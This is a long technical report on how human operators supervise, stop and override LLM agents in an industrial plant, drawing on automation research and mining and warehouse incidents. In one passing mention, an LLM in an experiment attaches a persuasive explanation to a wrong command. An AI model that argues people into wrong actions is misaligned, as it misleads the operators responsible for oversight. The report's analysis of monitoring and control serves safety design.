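The manifesto prescribes human guidance when the plant is within its limits but the situation is new to the agents. The rule is reasonable, but the software must first detect that a situation is new, and the manifesto does not explain how. Anomaly detection might help, but Hasan and colleagues tested their classifier on the same four types of fault they had trained it on. A company that wanted to rely on such a classifier would have to test it on types of fault absent from its training data.

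## How many agents one operator can supervise

Action checks handle routine requests, leaving people to deal with requests that keep failing, actions on the approval list and situations that are new to the agents. The operator on shift gets fewer but harder decisions, and may get them from several agents at once. A simple formula from research on robots estimates how many machines one person can supervise. With plausible figures for the detergent plant, it gives six agents, or 3.5 if the agents sometimes have to wait for attention. The formula assumes that the operator is alert, still knows how to run the process, and can deal with one agent without disturbing the others.

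### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators may be inattentive and out of practice. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, often with little support. Most of these tasks involve monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from agents requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can raise a tank's temperature smoothly to a new value with a few well-timed changes, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After a year or two of watching agents do the job, the experienced operator may control the tank like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary running, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

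Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state when they take over. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from an agent during a fault may have far less time.

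Studies of vigilance suggest that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Plants have traditionally made operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, though people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The operator must also judge decisions that the company automated because a computer makes them faster or better. If the planning software compares hundreds of schedules, nobody can repeat the comparison in real time, so the operator can only decide whether the result looks acceptable. If it doesn't, it is unclear whether to trust the operator or the software.

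Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and did not run a test of her own. She wrote about plants with conventional control computers, often monitored by former manual operators, and reported a concern that later generations would lack those operators' skills. Most of those operators have presumably retired. She also accepted that frequent alarms give people plenty of practice. The problem should therefore be worst where automation works best, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

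### Skill loss and automation bias

Pilots are a good group for studying skill loss because they hand much of their work to an autopilot but must be able to fly without it. In 2014, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

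This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected operators to lose the finer points of manual control, but the pilots kept most of them. Her concern about knowledge and diagnosis seems better supported. In the detergent plant, an operator who hasn't controlled a tank for a year could probably still adjust the steam valve by hand, but might take much longer to work out that the temperature sensor was wrong.

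Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students who had it followed the recommendation in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

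The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the rates probably don't apply to a control room, though the mechanism might. An operator who receives an alert whenever an agent fails will tend to take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. LLM agents can also add a persuasive explanation to a wrong command, as GPT-4o did in Xia's experiment.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

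Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. For the operator of tank 1, this means seeing that the stirrer has slowed, knowing that the bearing is worn, and expecting the batch to finish late. People can lose situation awareness when they are overloaded or bored.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis. Their term "lumberjack effect" comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. It describes a trade-off in which more automation improves people's performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails.

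The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it reached a later stage of the task or a higher level within a stage, following the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment and correlated the results with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step towards more automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

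| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the trade-off, but individual experiments varied widely, and two found better situation awareness with more automation. The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. In these, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

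If the finding holds, requiring approval before an agent acts does not avoid the problem, because an agent that proposes slowing the stirrer has already chosen an action. It would be safer for the agent to report the worn bearing and leave the operator to decide what to do.

All but four of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the pattern largely disappears in the few studies with professionals in realistic settings. A study of air traffic controllers, for example, found no effect on any of the measures. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may help predict what happens in simple work, but consider it a poor guide to complex plants.

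Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

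Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this study never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and software that guides a crew through procedures could well help with that. Situation awareness was measured by asking which plant parameters were important, so a crew could score well without knowing whether a particular valve was open. Eight crews per condition may also have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

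The objection about the valve seems decisive for agents. The nuclear study suggests that automation that works correctly need not make professionals lose track of their plant, which contradicts the simplest reading of Bainbridge. But it does not show how the same crews would cope if the software skipped a step or recommended the wrong one. In the detergent plant, the finding is relevant to a bearing that fails while the tank 1 agent is helping, but not to a tank 1 agent that misreads the bearing. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for complex workplaces.

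### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

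number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent in the detergent plant can run for 20 minutes before it needs the operator, who then spends 4 minutes on it. While that agent runs, the operator has time for five others, so one operator can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents.

With six agents, the operator is busy for the whole of every 24-minute cycle and has no time to answer the telephone or look at the plant as a whole. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator could spend about 17 of the 24 minutes on agents, which is enough for four.

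Cummings and Mitchell also point out that machines have to wait for people. An agent may stand in a queue while the operator deals with another, or it may need help without the operator realising it. They add this waiting time to the interaction time, because the agent is performing badly throughout:

number of agents = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction in the detergent plant involves 4 minutes of waiting, the estimate falls to 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5. This is still meant as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many agents a particular person can handle.

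In one simulation, a single operator supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator replanned when something unexpected happened and carried out critical actions such as arming and firing weapons. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. In a highly automated version, which relied on the operator only for exceptions, the reduction was still 36%. These reductions would cut an estimate of six agents to about two and four, respectively.

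Making agents more autonomous shortens the queue for the operator because they ask for help less often, but it does not shorten the time the operator takes to notice an agent that needs help and does not ask. This is probably the most useful finding in the fan-out research for supervision in a plant.

Fan-out can also rise without the work improving. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A smarter robot may need more elaborate instructions. If a new agent ran for 40 minutes unattended but took 10 minutes to instruct, fan-out would fall from six to five. Interaction also takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

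A company that wanted to use the formula would have to measure both times in its own plant. It could estimate neglect time from the gaps between an operator's interventions, but those gaps also depend on the operator's trust and attention. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which makes its neglect time look shorter than it is. An operator who has stopped paying attention would step in late and make it look longer. The company should therefore also use process data, such as when the temperature or mixing quality leaves the acceptable range.

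Researchers are still revising these models. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) say their model in *Fan-Out Revisited* is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. Goodrich, a co-author, helped devise the original metrics.

### Why collaboration lowers the estimate

The formula treats each agent as a separate job. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that they assume the robots in a team perform independent tasks, but in the detergent plant the agents' tasks depend on one another. If the operator overrules the tank 1 agent and speeds the stirrer up again, the batch no longer needs to move, so the tank 2 agent has a gap in its schedule and the bottling agent has to plan again. The operator now has to check what those two do as well, perhaps sooner than their neglect times would suggest.

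Supervision time adds up quickly. Suppose each agent needs 4 minutes of attention every 24 minutes, and each intervention also requires one minute to check every other agent.

| Agents | Time needed if the agents are independent | Time needed if they collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 24 minutes (33%) | 10 of 24 minutes (42%) |
| 3 | 12 of 24 minutes (50%) | 18 of 24 minutes (75%) |
| 4 | 16 of 24 minutes (67%) | 28 of 24 minutes (117%) |
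| 6 | 24 of 24 minutes (100%) | 54 of 24 minutes (225%) |

An operator can supervise four independent agents and stay under the 70% limit, but three collaborating agents already push the workload slightly over it. The one-minute check is an invented figure, but workload grows faster than the number of agents whenever a check on one agent has to extend to the others.

Collaboration can also save the operator work. If the tank agents correctly arrange a transfer between themselves, the operator doesn't have to. The extra load comes when one agent is wrong and the others have already acted on its message. A plant could therefore run for weeks with more agents than its operator can handle in a disturbance.

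One option is to put a single coordinating agent between the operator and the other agents. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on their design work on highly automated nuclear plants, ask whether people should deal with many agents or one "meta-agent", and whether one crew member should talk to the agents or the whole crew should share the task. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation. A coordinating agent would reduce the number of agents the operator talks to, but it would also determine what the operator hears about, and the operator would still have to find out which agent had caused a problem.

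The operating company, not the operator, normally decides how many agents one person supervises. If the company bases that number on the workload in quiet weeks, the operator will not have time to intervene when required in busier weeks, and may still be blamed afterwards.

### Alarm floods

Fan-out is also an average over time, but faults tend to arrive together. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

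The number of alarms was only part of the problem, and more attention to individual alarms would hardly have helped the operators. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process that would have let the operators work out what was happening. They kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

The industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2 treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two in ten minutes, and more than ten counts as a flood. If the operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes.

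Agents can reduce the number of alarms by handling minor faults themselves, but they can also add alarms. Suppose the stirrer bearing in tank 1 seizes. The tank 1 agent reports a failed skill, the tank 2 agent reports that it has no room for the batch, and the bottling agent reports a late order. Each agent retries, and the twin's alerting service adds a timeout for every failed attempt. With four messages from each of the three agents, this one fault produces a flood of twelve messages in a few minutes.

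The company can prevent some of this by reserving alarms for events that require a prompt response. A new production plan or a completed transfer belongs in a list that the operator reads when there is time. However, a harmful plan may also look routine, and the operator may then read it too late.

### Remedies and the people who tested them

Designers have proposed several ways to help operators keep up. The evidence for them varies widely, and none of the results in the table comes from agents running a working plant.

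| Remedy | Evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Displays of what individual automatic devices are doing | Better performance in two experiments | Licensed nuclear crews in a simulator |
| Displays of what an agent is doing | No similar benefit in one experiment | Licensed nuclear crews in a simulator |
| AI tool for organising work | Low reported workload, but no comparison | Ten people, mostly plant staff, with a prototype |
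| Grouped alerts | Argument only | None |
| Final decision left to a person | Faster responses when monitoring | People performing a pilot's task |
| Regular manual practice | Argument, with indirect support from tests of skill loss | None |

Explanations and displays have the best evidence, but it is less favourable to displays of agents. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, the crews benefited from screens that showed the activity of controllers, protective devices and other automation at the level of individual components. The equivalent in the detergent plant would be showing how the PLC is moving the steam valve. In the third experiment, software took over executing procedures and had its own agent displays, and the benefit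 did not appear.

This means that a company can't assume dashboards like those at Jülich will help its operators supervise better. It has to test whether they do, preferably with an agent that makes a mistake. The experiments don't prove that displays of agents are useless, because the third differed from the others in both the automation and how the screens showed it.

Operators may not need much control over how much information they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level did not improve accuracy over a fixed level. A designer could reasonably develop one good display before adding options.

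A newer approach gives people an AI tool to help with the load. *A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction* (Rahman, Billah and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that creates and prioritises tasks, estimates budgets and interprets technical drawings for plant managers. Ten people, most of them plant supervisors, tried it. They completed 93% of the tasks, made errors in 6% and took 2.4 minutes on average. They rated their mental demand at 1.8 out of 10 and their satisfaction at 4.4 out of 5.

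Rahman and colleagues conclude that the tool reduces mental workload, but nobody did the same tasks without it. Participants said it was less demanding than their usual tools, which is encouraging, but they were comparing from memory. Short office tasks in a simulated environment are also weak evidence for how the tool would perform in a control room, where the operator has to notice something unexpected while doing other work. A better test would be to give two groups of operators the same faults, with only one group using the AI tool, and compare how many faults each group missed and how long they took.

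Grouping alerts by cause is attractive because most messages in a flood repeat the same information. Bainbridge recommended some form of alarm analysis for large plants and warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. A twin could make grouping easier if agents call each other through it, because software can then trace the recorded requests from the late order back to the seized bearing and show the operator one alarm with eleven related messages beneath it. But if the steam valve on tank 2 sticks in the same minute, the software might group that message with the bearing alarm too. An experiment on grouped alerts should therefore include a second, unrelated fault and count how often operators miss it.

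Active tasks are meant to keep the operator involved between faults. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. People responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Both partial and full automation produced less tracking error than manual control, so leaving one decision to the pilot still kept some of the benefit of automation.

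The operator's task has to be real. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer. She also warns against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. In the detergent plant, the operator could make the decisions about batch transfers, which are infrequent and hard to reverse. If these decisions added 2 minutes to each interaction, the basic fan-out estimate would fall from 6 to 4.3. A company that wants involved operators therefore has to give them fewer agents.

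Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impossible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Neither kind can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

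A digital twin with a simulation model could provide much of this practice at little extra cost, although where the model is wrong, operators would learn the wrong plant behaviour. The results from the airline pilots suggest that the exercises should concentrate on diagnosis. An operator might run tank 2 by hand for half an hour each week and, in the simulator, work out why an agent that reports normal operation is ruining a batch. The manual exercise requires a plant that people can still run with its agents switched off.

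## How people stop, override and replace agents

An operator who spots a problem in time can pause an agent, overrule one of its decisions, cancel a task that several agents share, stop the machinery or run it by hand. The effect on safety depends on what the machines do next. Pausing an agent may leave its machine running, and a stopped machine may restart by itself. Some faults also develop faster than any person can respond.

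### Five ways to intervene

Operators at Jülich can change a target, repeat a failed capability or abort the agents' work, and the Industrial AI Agent Manifesto demands emergency stops and fallbacks. A company that provides such controls must also decide who may use them, what the other agents do in the meantime and who may restart. In the detergent plant, the rules could look like this:

| Intervention | Who may trigger it | What the other agents do | Who may restart |
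|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | The operator | Stop offering it work and plan without it | The operator |
| Override a target | The operator | Plan with the new value | The operator, by releasing the override |
| Abort a joint task | The operator | Go to an agreed end point and confirm it | The operator, after deciding what to do with the unfinished product |
| Emergency stop | Anyone in the plant | Send no commands to the stopped equipment | The operator, after someone has inspected the equipment |
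| Handover to manual control | The operator | Treat the equipment as run by a person | The operator, by handing it back |

If the operator pauses the tank 1 agent, it makes no new requests, but the PLC keeps the stirrer at 80 revolutions and the liquid at 60 °C because those were the last set points. This is usually what the operator wants, but the other agents need to be notified of the pause. Otherwise the tank 2 agent might keep its tank empty for a batch that never comes.

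After an operator overrides a value, the software should reject the agents' changes to it until the operator releases it. Otherwise, if the operator returns the stirrer to 120 revolutions, the tank 1 agent will still read the vibration and soon request a lower speed again. The software can also run the operator's own entry through the action check, which would catch a 12 typed instead of 120.

Aborting a joint task is harder, because how the agents should stop depends on how far they have got. Before a transfer begins, they can cancel it. Once 400 of 1,000 litres have moved, they have to stop the pump, close the valves and keep both part-batches stirred. An agent that misses the abort message will carry on, so the software should wait for every participant to confirm and alert the operator if one does not. If the agents arranged the task through direct calls, the software may have no record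 of which agents are taking part.

An emergency stop shouldn't depend on agents. If someone sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a bottling line, they press a red button and the safety controller stops the line. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, releasing the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to give a separate start command.

When an agent hands over to manual control, it should confirm that it has released control, and the screen should show the current valve position so that the operator can continue from there. The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) lists accidental switching between autonomous and other modes as a risk and advises mines to have procedures for checking, clearing and acknowledging each change. These measures help little if the operator's skills have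 faded.

More people should be able to stop equipment than to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually only interrupts production, while a mistaken restart can injure someone. The code's reporting rules reflect this difference in risk. A mine must report a machine that fails to stop on command or starts without an all-clear, but not one that fails to start.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

The code defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, "whether the equipment is operating or shut down". Some equipment is safer running than shut down, at least for a while.

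At a solar tower, the mirrors keep concentrating sunlight on the receiver whether or not an agent is working. If a stop command halted the heat-carrying fluid before the mirrors turned away, the receiver could overheat. If it froze the mirrors, the sun's movement would shift the light onto parts of the tower that may not withstand it. The safe order is to turn the mirrors away, keep the fluid flowing until the receiver has cooled, and then stop the fluid.

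Stopping a reacting batch in the wrong order can also be dangerous. Suppose tank 2 neutralises an acid with caustic soda, which releases heat. If someone stops the stirrer while the caustic soda keeps flowing in, unreacted liquid collects in layers. Restarting the stirrer then mixes the layers all at once, which may release an hour's worth of heat in minutes. The feed therefore has to stop first, while stirring and cooling continue. If a person is caught in the stirrer, it still has to stop immediately, so its emergency stop should also close the feed valve, and nobody should restart the stirrer without checking what has collected in the tank.

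A stop command cannot shorten the distance a vehicle needs to brake. In 2019 two autonomous trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, one travelling at 27 km/h and the other at 14 km/h. A company spokesperson told Mining Technology that the road was slick and one truck had slid into the other. The braking distance on level ground is roughly *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With an assumed coefficient of 0.6 on a dry road, a truck at 27 km/h stops in about 5 metres. At 0.15, on wet clay for instance, it needs about 19 metres. The system therefore has to slow the trucks or suspend work before the road becomes slippery. The code suggests ceasing operations in adverse weather but gives no detailed guidance on rain.

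Engineers have to write a stop sequence for each piece of equipment in advance. It makes sense to store the sequence in the PLC rather than in the agent, since the operator may be stopping the agent because it has failed.

### Why the safety controller stays separate

The detergent plant's safety controller has its own temperature sensor, its own steam valve and a short program that rarely changes. It reports to the twin but accepts no commands from it, so an agent can detect that the steam is off but cannot turn it back on.

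Keeping the safety controller separate from the ordinary controls matters most when those controls fail. Suppose the ordinary controls let the tank overheat once in ten years, and the safety controller fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. If both functions run on one computer, and one in twenty control failures also disables the protection, the yearly rate becomes 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about once in 170 years. The plant is then about six times as likely to lose both, even though neither part has become less reliable on its own.

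A separate controller is also easier to test, because engineers can try every condition in a short, fixed program, whereas an agent may change with each new model or prompt. Separation also helps with security, because an intruder who takes over the twin can send bad set points to the PLC but can't switch off the protection.

The mining code calls for layers of protection and for safety at least as good as in a conventional mine, even if machines lose contact with the main control system. A safety controller alone does not provide all of this, because it acts only long after the detergent has passed its own limit. The plant also needs a fallback between normal operation and the safety controller's intervention.

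### When the twin or the network fails

If the twin's broker fails, the agents' commands no longer get through and the operator can no longer monitor the agents. The PLCs and the safety controller keep running, and the SCADA screens still show the tanks if they have their own connection.

Each PLC needs a fallback for when commands stop. The agents' software could send it a signal every second, and the PLC could switch to its fallback after ten seconds without one. Keeping the last set point is sensible for the tank's temperature. A transfer pump should stop instead, because it could overflow tank 2 if it kept running.

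Restoring a connection can be more dangerous than losing it. An agent's request to start a pump, sent at 14:02, might arrive at 14:20, when a technician has the pump open. The software should discard expired requests and make the agents read the state of the plant again, and the operator should let the agents resume one at a time.

At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator put down the bucket and left the cab after communications failed, according to *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine*, a 2023 trade report in Australia's Mining Monthly. Communications came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and an autonomous truck hit the excavator before the operator could move its boom away. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told the publication that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate advised mines to review how they start up after an outage.

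### A time budget for taking over

Suppose the steam valve on tank 1 sticks open. An alarm sounds when the liquid reaches 62 °C, and the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute, so it will reach the 65 °C limit in 6 minutes. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose the fault and 2 to close another valve by hand. After those 7 minutes the liquid is at 65.5 °C, so the first response must be automatic.

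An automatic response only has to slow the problem down. If the PLC partly closes a second steam valve within a minute, when the liquid is at 62.5 °C, the rise slows to 0.2 °C a minute. The liquid then takes another 12.5 minutes to rise the remaining 2.5 °C, so it reaches the limit 13.5 minutes after the alarm instead of 6. If the operator still takes 7 minutes to stop the rise, the temperature peaks at about 63.7 °C.

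The company could try to speed up the operator instead. If the agent's record pointed to the valve and halved the time for diagnosis, the total would be 5 minutes, leaving 1 minute to spare. But an operator who was busy with another agent for 2 minutes would still be too late. An alarm at 61 °C would give the operator 2 more minutes, but it would also cause more false alarms if the temperature reaches that level in normal operation.

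An operator could also act first and diagnose afterwards, which would take 3 minutes. This is reasonable only if the action is safe whatever the cause, and software can usually take such an action sooner. The operator's judgement is more valuable afterwards, in deciding whether to save the batch and when to restart.

The company should base the time it allows on slow responses, since an average of 5 minutes may include many that take 7. On a mine road, the total time available may be a few seconds.

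### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

In Western Australia, a control system and the people running it assign routes to autonomous haul trucks. Each truck follows its route and reacts to obstacles it detects. In a 2019 statement reported by Fully Loaded, the state's mining regulator stressed that operators in control rooms on site and in Perth control these systems and must verify local conditions. However, the regulator's code of practice excludes remote operations centres.

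*Significant Incident Report No. 286*, which the regulator DMIRS issued in May 2021, describes how a network fault nearly led to two operators being hurt. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had lost contact and could not move by themselves, so they sent operators to recover them manually. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate other vehicles in the area.

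In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact, and the control system kept a "safety bubble" around them. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the second truck's way.

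The trucks were in "exception mode", a pause that ends automatically once its cause is gone. Operators are allowed to approach a truck only when it is suspended. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them, and earlier communication faults may have made the operators less wary. The trucks did not detect that anyone was about to board.

A technician who opens the detergent plant's stirrer motor faces the same danger if the tank agent has only paused. The display should show whether software can end the pause or only a person can, and the technician should also disconnect and lock the power supply. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025), on collisions involving autonomous equipment in New South Wales, includes effective isolation, release of stored energy and verification among its controls.

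DMIRS called for a review of boarding procedures so that people in the field can recognise when a truck is safe to approach. It also asked for robust networks and for a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls. It suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody has to board them.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes another incident, in which a control room operator on a night shift directed an autonomous truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time, and the driver suffered minor injuries.

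The cart had a display for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A driver on a dark mine road has to watch the road as well as the screen. At 40 km/h, the truck covered 11 metres a second, so a call to the control room would hardly have helped. The regulator blamed poor management of changes to the roads in the control system, a problem people could have corrected long before the truck turned.

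### Bulldozers at Wilpinjong

At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, one person in a control trailer supervised several semi-autonomous bulldozers. The operator assigned each dozer a strip of ground and drove the first pass remotely. The dozer then repeated the job by itself. After 12 passes without intervention, it would not continue until the operator reconnected.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a collision on 27 May 2019, when a trainee was supervising three dozers alongside an experienced operator. After lunch, the driver of a manned excavator believed all three had moved to the southern end of the site, but one was still working in the north. The excavator passed the end of the earth bank separating it from the dozers and entered the path of the northern dozer, which was reversing.

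The trainee could have overridden any dozer at any time, but had just switched to another dozer, which had stopped working, and was trying to find the fault. The screen showed four camera views of the selected dozer and two small ones of each of the others. It did not show the excavator's position, because one of the excavator's tracking systems was broken and the mine had never fitted the other. The area cameras that should have given an overview had not been reset.

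The dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. It kept driving towards its programmed position, striking the excavator several more times, until its tracks lost grip. Five seconds later the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator driver had tried to radio the control trailer but could not get through because of other radio traffic. By the time he reached the trailer on another channel, the dozer had stopped. He was unhurt.

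The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 and had four by 2018. Its risk assessment did not cover whether the larger fleet needed more controls, a problem that fan-out calculations are meant to identify. The mine had considered collision avoidance for manned machines but judged it not reasonably practicable.

After the accident, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that raises an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20. Anyone entering the area must now carry a portable device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres, for any reason. The excavator driver would no longer have to reach someone by radio and explain the problem to get a dozer stopped.

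An operator can override the proximity stop to recover a dozer, but only for 30 seconds at a time. The mine also added a separate screen for the overview camera and required at least two slots between manned machines and a working dozer. It concluded that it no longer needed the banks of earth. This decision is debatable because the banks, though they had proved unreliable, did not depend on a connection. The mine now checks before each use that the electronic systems are working.

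### Ocado's robot warehouses

The British grocery company Ocado uses robots that drive on top of a large grid and lift out containers of food. In *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors*, the local fire authority describes them as travelling autonomously, but CNN (2021) reports that they are "not autonomous but orchestrated". According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, which is based on an interview with Ocado's then chief technology officer, a central system contacts each robot ten times a second and clears it to move to a particular place. When the robot leaves a square, it reports that the square is free.

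In principle, such a fleet is easy to halt, because the central system can stop granting clearances. A plant with independent agents can be halted this way only if every command passes through one place, such as the twin. Ocado also has a digital twin of its warehouse at Erith, in London, but Ingenia describes it as a tool for testing software and replaying past data, so it is closer to a digital shadow or a model.

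Ingenia wrote that the clearances prevent collisions even if a robot breaks down. But in July 2021 three robots collided at Erith and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The company reports that the sprinklers worked and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reports that around 800 staff had left before the fire brigade arrived. Ocado's statement does not explain why the clearances failed, who could have stopped the robots or what the company changed afterwards, so little can be learned about oversight from the fire.

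An earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover is better documented. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs it from the company's own video footage:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical fault during charging sets a robot alight |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detectors have missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on while engineers are fighting the fire themselves |
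| Later | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then turn them back on and call the fire service |

The call came about an hour after the fire started. Firefighters could not reach the burning part of the grid, which Ocado had not designed for people to enter, and after four days the building was a total loss. The cameras had recorded the fire from the beginning, but nobody acted on the pictures for more than half an hour. The robots' central control did not help either, because stopping a burning robot does not put out the fire.

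According to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, after a robot caught fire, Ocado added local smoke detectors and heat sensors and removed the plastic lids from its robots. These changes help people notice a fire sooner, but they do not determine who may switch off the sprinklers.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority considers the five-minute switch-off a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to work as designed, because the fire grew considerably during that time. Its *Presentation* (2019) also lists the late call as a factor, so it is uncertain whether the sprinklers alone could have saved the building. The sprinklers were independent of the robots and their software, as a safety system should be, but staff could still turn them off. With a 30-second limit like the one at Wilpinjong, the water would have come back on four and a half minutes earlier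 unless somebody had renewed the override.

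## How a decision is traced to those responsible

When a plan made by agents goes wrong, the operating company has to work out what happened and who should answer for it. Good records can show which agent acted on which data, but not who should answer for the result, because that also depends on what each person knew and could have changed.

### A spoiled batch

Suppose the detergent plant buys its steam from the factory next door, which sends a forecast every morning and an update whenever something changes. The plant has also added an LLM planning agent to schedule its batches. At 06:00 the forecast shows steam available all day. At 08:00 the neighbour reports that a boiler repair will cut off the steam from 11:00 to 15:00, but the plant's software fails to download the update.

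The twin's alerting service sends the operator the message "Source 7: update failed". The bottling line has just jammed, so the message is one of 14 in ten minutes, and the operator misses it. At 09:00 the planning agent uses the old forecast to schedule a four-hour batch in tank 1. The plan passes the action check because the check limits the age of sensor readings but not forecasts, and its simulation uses the same old forecast. The tank 1 agent follows the plan and starts heating at 10:00. The steam stops at 11:00, and by 12:30 the liquid has cooled below 55 °C and the batch is ruined.

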